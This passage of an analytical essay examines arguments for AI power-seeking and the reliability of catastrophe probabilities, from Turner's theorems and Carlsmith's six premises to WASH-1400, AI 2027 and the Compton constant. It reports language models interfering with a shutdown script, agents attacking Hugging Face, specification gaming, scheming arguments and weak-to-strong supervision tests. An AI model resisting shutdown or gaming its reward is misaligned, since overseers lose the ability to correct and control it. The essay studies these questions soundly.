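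Applying the theorems to real AI systems requires several assumptions. The real world would have to resemble a decision process with a permanent shutdown state and many lasting alternatives, and the AI would have to be close to optimal for some reward function. That reward function would also have to be fairly typical of the functions made by rearranging its rewards among states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but add that this may be hard.

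### Four quiet rooms

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how easily the count can change. He replaces the shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose the robot's Dreamland has four rooms. The robot can now end up in six places, and we can assign them rewards from 1 to 6 in 720 different orders. The highest reward is in Dreamland in 480 of those orders, so most reward functions now lead the robot there.

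Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. They can accept the conclusion, but then the danger is easy to remove, because we can give every AI a large enough Dreamland. He calls this the problem of threat durability. Or they can object that a sophisticated agent would see that the four rooms are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad sympathises with this objection, but it depends on how the agent values states rather than on counting them.

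The numbers support him. If the four quiet rooms must all have the same reward, only three values remain to be ordered, and Dreamland is best in 2 of the 6 orders, as shutdown was. Likewise, on the other side, if B and C are two ends of one bench and the robot doesn't care where it sits, shutdown is best half the time. Someone has to decide which differences matter to the agent's goals before counting the orders.

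A defender can say that this is easier in real life than in the puzzle. An AI can cure a disease, win a lawsuit or write a novel only if it stays on, and the goals people give to machines distinguish between these outcomes. I think this is a good reason to expect an AI with an ambitious task to do better by staying on, but it depends on knowing something about the task.

### What rearranged rewards have to do with an actual system

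An agent acts on the reward function it has, so rearranged versions of that function do not affect its behavior. Thorstad calls this the motivational inertness of permutations. The number of rearranged versions that make power-seeking optimal is relevant to a real AI only if its designers could easily have ended up with one of them by mistake.

He gives the example of meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Somebody could point out that he could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, and that helping is best in only a quarter of the ways to rearrange the values of these four options. Adding more crimes to the list would make the fraction as small as we like, but it would not make him any more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not pick his values by shuffling them.

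The same point applies to the robot. Suppose its designers succeed with probability *q* in giving it a reward function that makes shutdown best when they want it, and otherwise get a random arrangement of rewards. If *q* is 0.9 and there are two other rooms, the robot accepts shutdown with probability 0.9 + 0.1/3, or about 93 percent. With 1,000 other rooms, the figure is about 90 percent. The extra rooms reduce it by only three percentage points, whereas lowering *q* to 0.5 with 1,000 other rooms would reduce it by about 40, and the theorems give no information about *q*.

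Some researchers expect *q* to be low for very capable systems because developers often reward something that only approximates what they want. Thorstad describes a program that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered but was rewarded for having few visibly dry ones, so it put a bucket over its head. He doubts that such mistakes will lead to catastrophes, because current language models understand instructions far better than these simple programs did. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right moral reasons.

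That answer is evidence that the model can recognise an atrocity described in a single question, but it is weaker evidence about what a system will do during a long task in which nobody asks about right and wrong. Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and says that those who expect a catastrophe must argue that an AI would lack one or the other. He also complains that they treat AI as wise enough to overpower humanity and too foolish to grasp why it shouldn't. But a very intelligent system could understand the reason and give it no weight, as some intelligent people do.

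### From keeping options open to taking over

Finally, Thorstad objects that the theorems support a different premise from the one their users need. Bostrom's thesis is that certain means would help with many goals and that many agents will pursue those means. Thorstad points out that the second claim does not follow from the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

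An argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue some of these means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Most people want money, but fewer would rob a bank to get it, and very few want to rule the world. A proof that agents prefer more options to fewer does not show how far they will go to get them.

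The technical meaning of "power" makes this gap easy to miss. A medical student who passes her exams gains power in Turner and colleagues' sense, because she can now achieve more of the goals she might have. So does an AI that puts itself in a better position to save whales. In ordinary speech, a machine that "seeks power" is trying to control people, and readers who know only the paper's title are likely to assume that meaning.

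In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if we knew nothing about its desires and picked them at random. He found that the agent would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its current desires, and making choices that leave it more choices later. He found no bias towards acquiring resources or self-improvement, which are also on Bostrom's list.

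Gallow therefore agrees with Turner and colleagues that there is a bias towards keeping options open, but he doubts that it would lead an AI to disempower people. According to Thorstad, one of Gallow's reasons is that a world without independent people might offer an agent fewer options, since there would be fewer agents to deal with. A bias towards keeping some options is also weaker than a bias towards having as many as possible. Thorstad concludes that we cannot get a strong prediction about AI from almost no assumptions about how people design and train it.

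Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, has defended a more modest connection between goals and power-seeking. He observes that few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. How far an agent goes depends on its abilities and circumstances as well as its goals, so an AI that could take over easily would be more dangerous than one that could not. He has conceded that the discussion of instrumental convergence was among the weakest parts of his report. He sees no clean argument that AIs that could not take over easily will seek power in harmful ways, only a list of problems that become more worrying as a takeover gets easier.

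Evidence can strengthen or weaken Carlsmith's version of the argument. Operators can limit a system's access, monitor what it does, and make cooperation more rewarding than theft, as employers do with contractors. Whether those measures will work against a system that is better at hacking than its supervisors depends on the particular system and safeguards.

### Agents that are not optimal

No real AI follows an optimal policy for anything as complicated as the world. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli answered this objection in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They found that the earlier results depend on a decision-maker being retargetable rather than optimal. A decision-maker is retargetable if we can redirect its choices by changing a parameter such as its reward function.

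For example, the robot could look for the worst of its three destinations instead of the best, or pick at random among those worth at least 2. Both rules treat shutdown differently from B or C only because of its reward, so over all six orders the robot chooses each destination, including shutdown, a third of the time. The same is true of any rule that depends only on the destinations' rewards, not their names.

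This is a real advance because it covers clumsy agents as well as perfect ones. It doesn't cover a program that presses random keys in Pac-Man, which soon gets eaten because staying alive takes a long series of good moves. Turner also gives imitation as an exception, because a system that copies people favors what people do over what they don't. The result also doesn't answer Thorstad's Dreamland example. With four quiet rooms and two others, the same label-blind rules send the robot to Dreamland two times in three.

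Turner extended the argument to trained systems in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He predicted that they would tend to seek power for most reward functions, but only to the extent that they optimise the reward their developers trained them on.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to relax that condition in a 2023 paper, "Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents". They assume that a system learns a goal chosen at random from all those that fit the rewards it received in training. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that when the system faces a new situation in which it can accept or avoid shutdown, it will probably avoid it.

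Their model improves on the earlier one by including training. But it still relies on a random choice, now among the goals that training has not ruled out. Developers would want to know whether training favours some of those goals over others.

### Turner's change of mind

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a version of this criticism with Turner early on. He told Turner that an optimal policy for a realistic environment would be an impossibly large cheat sheet, which is different from skill. Turner compared his model to the physicist's spherical cow, a simplification that one can improve later. He has since written that he was very wrong to disagree with Ngo and that ignoring the advice made his work much less useful.

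Turner's main regret is that the 2021 paper strongly encouraged readers to confuse a system's reward with its goal. Reinforcement learning uses reward to strengthen or weaken a system's tendencies, but that does not guarantee that the system will pursue reward, or even the thing the reward was meant to track. In one experiment that Thorstad cites, a program that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys became plentiful. Turner calls the paper's focus on optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame", and he has added disclaimers to it.

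He went further in a 2024 essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, writing that the confusion led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. In a footnote he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", having written two papers on them.

The essay's main target is a related argument, that training will probably produce a schemer because there are more ways for an AI to be a schemer than to be honest. Turner borrows a comparison from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Suppose we train a network to add single digits by showing it 80 of the 100 possible sums. Each of the other 20 could have any answer from 0 to 18, so about 4 × 10²⁵ functions fit the training examples, and only one of them adds correctly. By the counting argument, the network should almost certainly fail on new sums, but networks trained on addition can learn to answer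 sums they have not seen. The prediction is wrong because the argument counts all the functions equally, while training favours some heavily over others.

This does not show that training will favour honest systems. Turner says he is only removing an argument for pessimism, and he still worries about people who deliberately turn AI into agents and about governments that misuse it. He has given up the assumption that trained AI systems are like the optimal agents in his model, but the theorems remain true and he has not withdrawn them. He still thinks they are informative about decision-makers that choose between plans by, for example, how many diamonds each would produce.

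Such a correction may not reach everyone who relied on the theorem. One safety researcher told Turner that she had often used his paper to explain instrumental convergence to colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, because a formal conference paper suited them much better than Omohundro's essay. The form of the argument mattered even to these colleagues, who were specialists in reinforcement learning and could check the mathematics. Turner was also reluctant to publicise the second paper because he feared it would strengthen worries about utility maximisation that he had come to see as subtly misguided.

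### What misbehaving agents add

Since 2025, people who worry about power-seeking have been able to discuss the behaviour of real AI systems as well as theorems. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that year that some language models had interfered with a script that was about to shut them down before they finished a task. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face is another example.

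These observations of particular systems support a different sort of claim from the theorems. Turner and colleagues reason about all possible reward functions without looking at any machine, whereas a tester reports what one machine did with the goals its training actually gave it. One clear case refutes the claim that AI systems never do such things. It also weakens Thorstad's suggestion that examples of badly learned goals come mostly from very simple systems.

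However, the incidents don't confirm the theorems. A model may block a shutdown script because it has learned to finish tasks, which would explain its behaviour without counting rearranged rewards. By METR's account, the Hugging Face agents had a similarly narrow aim. Agents can do a great deal of damage in pursuing such an aim, but having it is very different from wanting permanent control over humanity.

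Observation also has limits that a theorem doesn't. Testers who watch 300 runs and see no attempt to avoid shutdown can't rule out a 1 percent rate, because at that rate about 5 percent of such tests would show no attempts. They learn still less about next year's model, or about how this year's would behave if it had a real chance of escaping. But developers can change the training and run the test again, and outsiders can repeat it. People who disagree about an incident can run another experiment, but the theorem's mathematical model offers no obvious next step when they disagree about which rearrangements of reward are likely.

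Turner's essay is compatible with this evidence, because his argument against scheming was about systems that mostly learn to imitate text, with only light reinforcement learning afterwards. When a commenter asked about training an AI for a very long time on tasks that reward it for results, until it learns to pursue outcomes in general, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea.

### Policy and the strength of the argument

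Thorstad believes that governments have given existential risk from AI more attention than the arguments justify. His examples include the international summit that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023 and a California bill of 2024. Turner similarly wrote in 2024 that lobbyists, activists and researchers were in Washington asking for policies, some of which seemed to rest on unsound arguments.

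The more burdensome a policy is, the stronger the argument it needs. A government that wants to ban a technology because machines will inevitably seek power has to defend that prediction. To require laboratories to test whether their systems accept shutdown, it needs only to think the question worth asking. The theorems may help to justify such tests, because they show that we should not take an AI's willingness to be switched off for granted when we know little about its goals.

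Turner suggests rules under which we take specific countermeasures, chosen in advance, if we see a system seeking power on its own. Legislators could understand and debate such a rule without following a proof. They would still have to decide what counts as seeking power, and they could not use the 2021 paper's definition, because under it a robot can seek power by walking down a corridor.

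## Stated probabilities for catastrophes that have never happened

An insurer who gives a driver a 5 percent chance of an accident next year has usually counted what happened to thousands of similar drivers. A researcher who gives humanity a 5 percent chance of losing control to AI by 2070 has no past cases to count, so the figure is the researcher's judgment of how likely that is. Anyone who sees only the number can easily mistake that judgment for a measurement.

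In the early 1970s, no large power reactor had yet had the kind of accident that people feared most, so nuclear engineers tried to estimate the chance of one from how often pipes broke and pumps failed.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In August 1972 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, told Congress that his agency was studying reactor risks. Congress had to decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led the study, which is usually known by its report number, WASH-1400.

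Rasmussen's team used probabilistic risk assessment, which computes the chance of an accident from the estimated chances of the component failures that lead to it. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system on whether that system works. The chance of any path through the tree is the product of the chances along it. Analysts find the chance that a safety system fails from a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to the valves, switches and human errors that could cause it.

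Suppose a large pipe in a reactor bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, each of two emergency pumps fails one time in 100, and the building fails to contain the radioactivity one time in ten. If these failures are independent, the chance that all of them happen in a given year is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in 100 million. Now suppose that one pump failure in ten has a cause that stops both pumps, such as a flooded room or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. The chance that both fail rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and the accident becomes about 11 times as likely. Engineers may have good records of how often one pump fails but almost none of how often two fail together.

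On 30 October 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work that January, announced the final report. Its press release put the chance that somebody living near a reactor would die in an accident at one in five billion a year, or one death every 500 years among ten million neighbours. The NRC also claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. The study's executive summary, written for general readers, said that with a hundred plants operating, a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that did so. No meteorite is known to have killed 1,000 people, so both probabilities were calculated rather than observed.

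According to the abstract of *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979), people widely quoted the Rasmussen report's executive summary as showing that reactors were extremely safe. Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, and in July 1977 the agency appointed a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. The group reported on 7 September 1978, and the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress the agency's statement on the findings the following January.

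Lewis's group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed the study greatly understated their uncertainty. Data were often inadequate, nobody knew how to quantify common causes like the flooded room, and some of the statistical methods were questionable. Rasmussen's staff had also ignored or evaded some good criticisms of the draft. Lewis told the NRC that the executive summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that it should not have served as the report's summary.

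The group still thought that event trees and fault trees, with enough data, were the best tool available. On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted all of the group's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not consider the study's figure for overall risk reliable, but it supported wider use of the method. Its staff could use the figures to compare designs, as long as they took account of the criticisms and did not make the figures the main basis for a decision. Comparing designs is a sensible use, because if analysts are wrong by a factor of ten about how often pipes burst, the error applies to both designs and the ratio between their estimated risks stays the same.

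This distinction was hard to get across. The headline of Science News' *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979) applies to the whole study, but the archive entry for an NRC letter records that the agency had not withdrawn its support for WASH-1400 itself. In contrast to the newspapers, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the nuclear industry's research institute, EPRI, concludes that the study's numbers were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of four at most.

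Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Even this accident could not show whose estimates were right, because a single accident is compatible with a wide range of small probabilities.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Lewis's group was worried about errors inside the calculation. A calculation also can't include the chance that its whole approach is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this as an equation. Let X be the catastrophe, let A mean that the argument about its probability is sound, and let ¬A mean that the argument is not sound. Then:

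P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it does. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under 10⁻⁹ to the overall probability of catastrophe, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

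Ord and colleagues support their one-in-1,000 estimate for the chance of a flaw with evidence of mistakes in other work. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though lives depend on it. In 1954 the physicists who designed an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

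There is much less evidence for the other invented number, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. The table varies only this number, keeping the reported risk at 10⁻⁹ and the chance of a flaw at 10⁻³.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
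| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The equation shows that anyone who claims a risk of one in a billion must also defend a second figure, which the report doesn't contain. It can't establish that the risk is one in a million, because a flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion.

Some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the whole Earth into a different kind of matter. Physicists used an argument with around 30 steps to calculate that the chance was below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step has only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated upper limit.

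After the collider had run for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. Physicists had relied on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be around to notice if they had. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

A second independent argument helps, because both have to fail before the conclusion is in doubt. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, physicists argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, and that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge. They also argued that if stable, neutral black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed certain dense stars long ago. Michelangelo Mangano, one of those physicists, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks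 in Scientific Research* (2017). For that to be the overall chance, the second term of the equation must also be below 10⁻⁴⁰, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of their reasoning.

Ord and colleagues apply the equation to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk rises to about one in ten million.

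### Carlsmith's six premises

Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe are far higher than these. If an estimate is 5 percent, a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument behind it is flawed barely affects it. But a forecast about machines nobody has built is much more likely than one in 1,000 to be flawed.

The best-known worked estimate is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. He divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The table shows his figures, and its last column gives the overall probability if only that row's figure were ten percentage points lower or higher. The last premise's figure can rise only to 100 percent.

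| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Total if 10 points lower or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% | 4.3% or 5.9% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 4.5% or 5.8% |
| It is much harder to build such AI that won't seek power in unintended ways than AI that would but still looks worth using | 40% | 21% | 3.9% or 6.4% |
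| Some of these systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 4.3% or 5.9% |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 3.9% or 6.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 4.6% or 5.4% |

Changing any one of the six figures by ten points makes no great difference, but the changes compound. If all six are ten points lower, the combined probability is 1.6 percent, and if all are ten points higher, with the last at 100 percent, it is 12.7 percent. Few people could say why they chose 65 percent rather than 55, yet that much uncertainty in every figure produces an eightfold range. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave results from about 1 to about 40 percent. He also wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what was on his mind. In May 2022 he added a note that it was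 now above 10 percent.

Carlsmith makes each probability conditional on the premises before it, so unlike the prosecutor in the Collins case, he does not assume that the premises are independent. This makes the multiplication valid, but it is hard to imagine what one would believe in a world where, say, four unlikely things had already happened. People are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the answer. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that happen in ways the premises leave out.

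He checked the total by rewriting the argument with three premises, whose probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent also multiply to about 5 percent. But he had tried to keep the two versions consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence. A better check would use estimates from people who had never seen the longer version.

Applying Ord and colleagues' equation to Carlsmith's estimate shows that a possible flaw in an argument can lower a moderate estimate as well as raise it. Suppose there is an even chance that his six premises describe the problem badly. If the risk in that case is 0.1 percent, the overall risk is about 2.6 percent, and if it is 20 percent, the overall risk is about 12.6 percent.

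The way people combine uncertain figures also matters. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates treats the factors as ranges instead of single numbers. His best estimate of the risk is 1.6 percent, and he thinks the true figure is probably under 3 percent. The result depends partly on the type of average used. If one expert says 50 percent and another says 0.5 percent, the ordinary average is about 25 percent, but the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 5 percent. In the forum discussion of the essay, one reader thought the case for the geometric mean was much weaker than its supporters implied.

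Carlsmith asks readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". He gives them because he thinks a phrase like "significant risk" makes it harder for people to find out where they disagree. People lose that benefit when they repeat the 5 percent estimate without the six premises behind it.

### p(doom) and public policy

People who discuss AI risk often ask for one another's p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They seldom say which catastrophe, by what date, or whether it includes harm that people do with AI on purpose. Carlsmith's 5 percent covers only power-seeking AI before 2070, so somebody could share all his opinions and still have a higher p(doom). Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called her outlook optimistic because her figure was only 15 percent.

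The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that these probabilities mislead because experts turn a vague fear into a figure and officials turn the figure back into a vague feeling. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments should restrict people's freedom only for reasons they can explain to those people, and that nobody can explain these probabilities.

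Forecasters might justify a probability with similar past events, as insurers do, but extinction by AI has no close precedent. titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would predict almost no risk, but would describe today's systems and not the ones people are worried about. Forecasters might also calculate a probability from a theory, but nobody has a theory for AI like the one astronomers use for asteroids. Small impacts are common, and the link between an asteroid's size and the frequency of impacts lets astronomers estimate how often large ones occur.

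That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. They gave these probabilities for AI causing human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| People with strong forecasting records | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

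Few people changed their minds, even though the institute paid for successful persuasion.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions would not reveal a tendency to exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the two answer different questions, it takes roughly 100 million answers for a standard scoring rule to reliably rank the better one higher.

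This figure applies only if the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both scores, and about 1,400 questions on events with a true chance below 1 percent are enough. Testers could therefore catch a forecaster who habitually exaggerates the probability of rare events. The harder problem is that skill at predicting coups or earthquakes may not carry over to AI, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about precedents.

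Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are still useful for such events because they show the public who consistently predicts AI progress accurately and because they complement tools such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this, since they favour forecasts of milestones such as test scores or effects on jobs. They disagree with Hickman mainly over whether a forecaster's good record on milestones is a reason to trust their forecasts of extinction.

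A stronger reply is that officials have to act on some view of the risk, even an unstated one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers warned against the 1986 launch without large statistical trials. When doing nothing is also a choice, an agency has to work with experts' rough judgements. Aryeh Englander made a similar point in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the blog that published the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. Englander asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the danger.

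They want policies that do good even if the risk is negligible. Englander would add that policies should also do good if the risk is high. Few measures will meet both conditions, but independent testing and secure storage of the most capable models might.

Another commenter pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which even an accurate p(doom) does not measure. Someone who gives a 50 percent chance of catastrophe may think that no law would help, while someone who gives 2 percent may think that a testing law would halve the risk. The second person has the better reason to vote for the law. Experts could help more by stating the probability of catastrophe with and without the policy.

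### The timelines model behind *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills everyone. They backed the story with research supplements and computer code. Within weeks the site had almost a million visitors, and members of the team spoke at Harvard, at OpenAI and to the Federation of American Scientists.

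The story also seems to have reached Vice President JD Vance. In January 2026 two Romanian outlets retold the same article from *The Guardian*. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* says Vance "appeared" to refer to the scenario when he discussed an arms race with China in May 2025, while HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) states as fact that he referred to it.

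The forecast of when AI would outperform human programmers relied partly on time horizons, which METR measures. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Eli Lifland and a colleague started with a horizon of 15 minutes that would double in four and a half months. They split most of their confidence about equally between a constant doubling time and one that shrinks by 10 percent with each doubling.

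On that curve the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together take 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The computational physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, showed that this happens wherever the curve starts. The table gives the time to reach Lifland's threshold of ten years of work and his colleague's of a month and a half, without allowing for AI speeding up research. It also includes a model that starts with a horizon 60 billion times shorter.

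| Starting horizon | Goal | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years of work | 234 months | 45 months |

Under steady doubling, the starting point matters a great deal. With the 10 percent reduction, a program that can barely do anything overtakes every human programmer only eight months later than a useful one, so the forecast depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. Lifland's original model included no uncertainty about the 10 percent.

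titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both bent upwards and matched the past almost equally well, but for 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Other plausible choices gave dates from less than a year away to never.

The forecasters preferred a second method that began by fitting a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills. titotal found that the code never used this curve. It used the forecasters' own dates for when AI would master the test, one of which was well before the date the curve gave. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then apologised after finding the dates in a table in the write-up, but still thought the text gave readers the wrong impression. Members of the team had also circulated a graph as the model's prediction, though it did not come from the model.

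Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted the point about the graph, dropped one of the arguments for the accelerating curve and paid titotal $500. He defended using judgement to adjust calculated figures, and said that guessing parameters was better than leaving out important factors. He still thought the central claim, that AI might surpass human programmers by 2027, was a serious possibility. He considered theirs the best published timelines model and invited others to do better.

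One reader replied that it is useful to know what well-informed people expect, but that functions they chose to match their expectations are a different kind of evidence from a trend in the data. Lifland agreed that a disclaimer might have helped. He hesitated to add one because it might "update non-rationalists" (readers outside his online community) "too much toward thinking it's useless". He may have been right about those readers, but they are also the least able to recognize the guesses without a disclaimer.

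Publishing the code made the criticism possible, much as giving numbers had exposed the assumptions in the 1969 missile dispute. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, was written by someone who had already run the simulation with the chance of the accelerating curve set to about zero. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanks titotal but objects that he sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

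### Revising the date

In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. The most likely year and the median are easy to confuse. If a forecaster gives 20 percent to 2027 and 10 percent to each of the next eight years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is the end of 2030, when the total probability reaches 50 percent.

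Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace on quantitative measures. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July. By publishing dated predictions, they allowed the kind of accountability Hickman wants, though they graded the predictions themselves.

Their forecasts then moved earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because of new data from METR, and partly because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, who cut the time horizon he thought such an AI needed from three years to one. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines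 Update* that their original method had "huge weaknesses". They were not sure that any finite time horizon matched the AI they were forecasting, and added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They were reacting to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

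If the forecast comes true, Kokotajlo's team will deserve credit for taking an early date seriously when many people dismissed it. That won't show that the 2025 curve was sound, because the curve would have given nearly the same date for a program that started with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The newer forecast has a better basis because it starts from an estimate of what one company is achieving now, and METR can revise that estimate as it learns more.

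### The Compton constant

In 2025 Tegmark and three of his students at MIT proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a very powerful AI. They named it after Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. Before the first test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

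Hans Bethe, who had worked on whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, later rejected the idea that there had ever been a probability of it. The physicists had compared the energy the reaction would produce with the energy it would lose as radiation, and found that it would always lose more. A figure like three in a million could therefore only describe the chance that they had the physics wrong.

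Tegmark's team tried to do something similar for AI by having weaker language models supervise stronger ones in four games. They rated the players on a scale like the one used in chess, and estimated that supervision would succeed against an AI 400 points stronger about 52 percent of the time in a debating game and less than 14 percent of the time in the others. Other researchers can repeat these measurements, but turning them into a probability of losing control requires assuming that catching a liar in a game resembles supervising a system that runs laboratories or power grids.

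The name also suggests a fixed quantity, like the speed of light, but the chance of losing control would differ between companies and change whenever one improved its safeguards. Tegmark hoped that if several companies reached similar figures, governments would feel pressure to agree on safety rules. But companies that used the same games and the same assumption would get similar figures even if the assumption were false.

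## Expected value and formal papers before funders

A donor deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe has to estimate its probability, how much would be lost, and how far a grant would lower the probability. Some donors multiply these quantities and compare the result with the good that the same money would do elsewhere, for example by preventing malaria. Some applicants also offer theorems as evidence that their research is worth funding.

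### A hundred million lives

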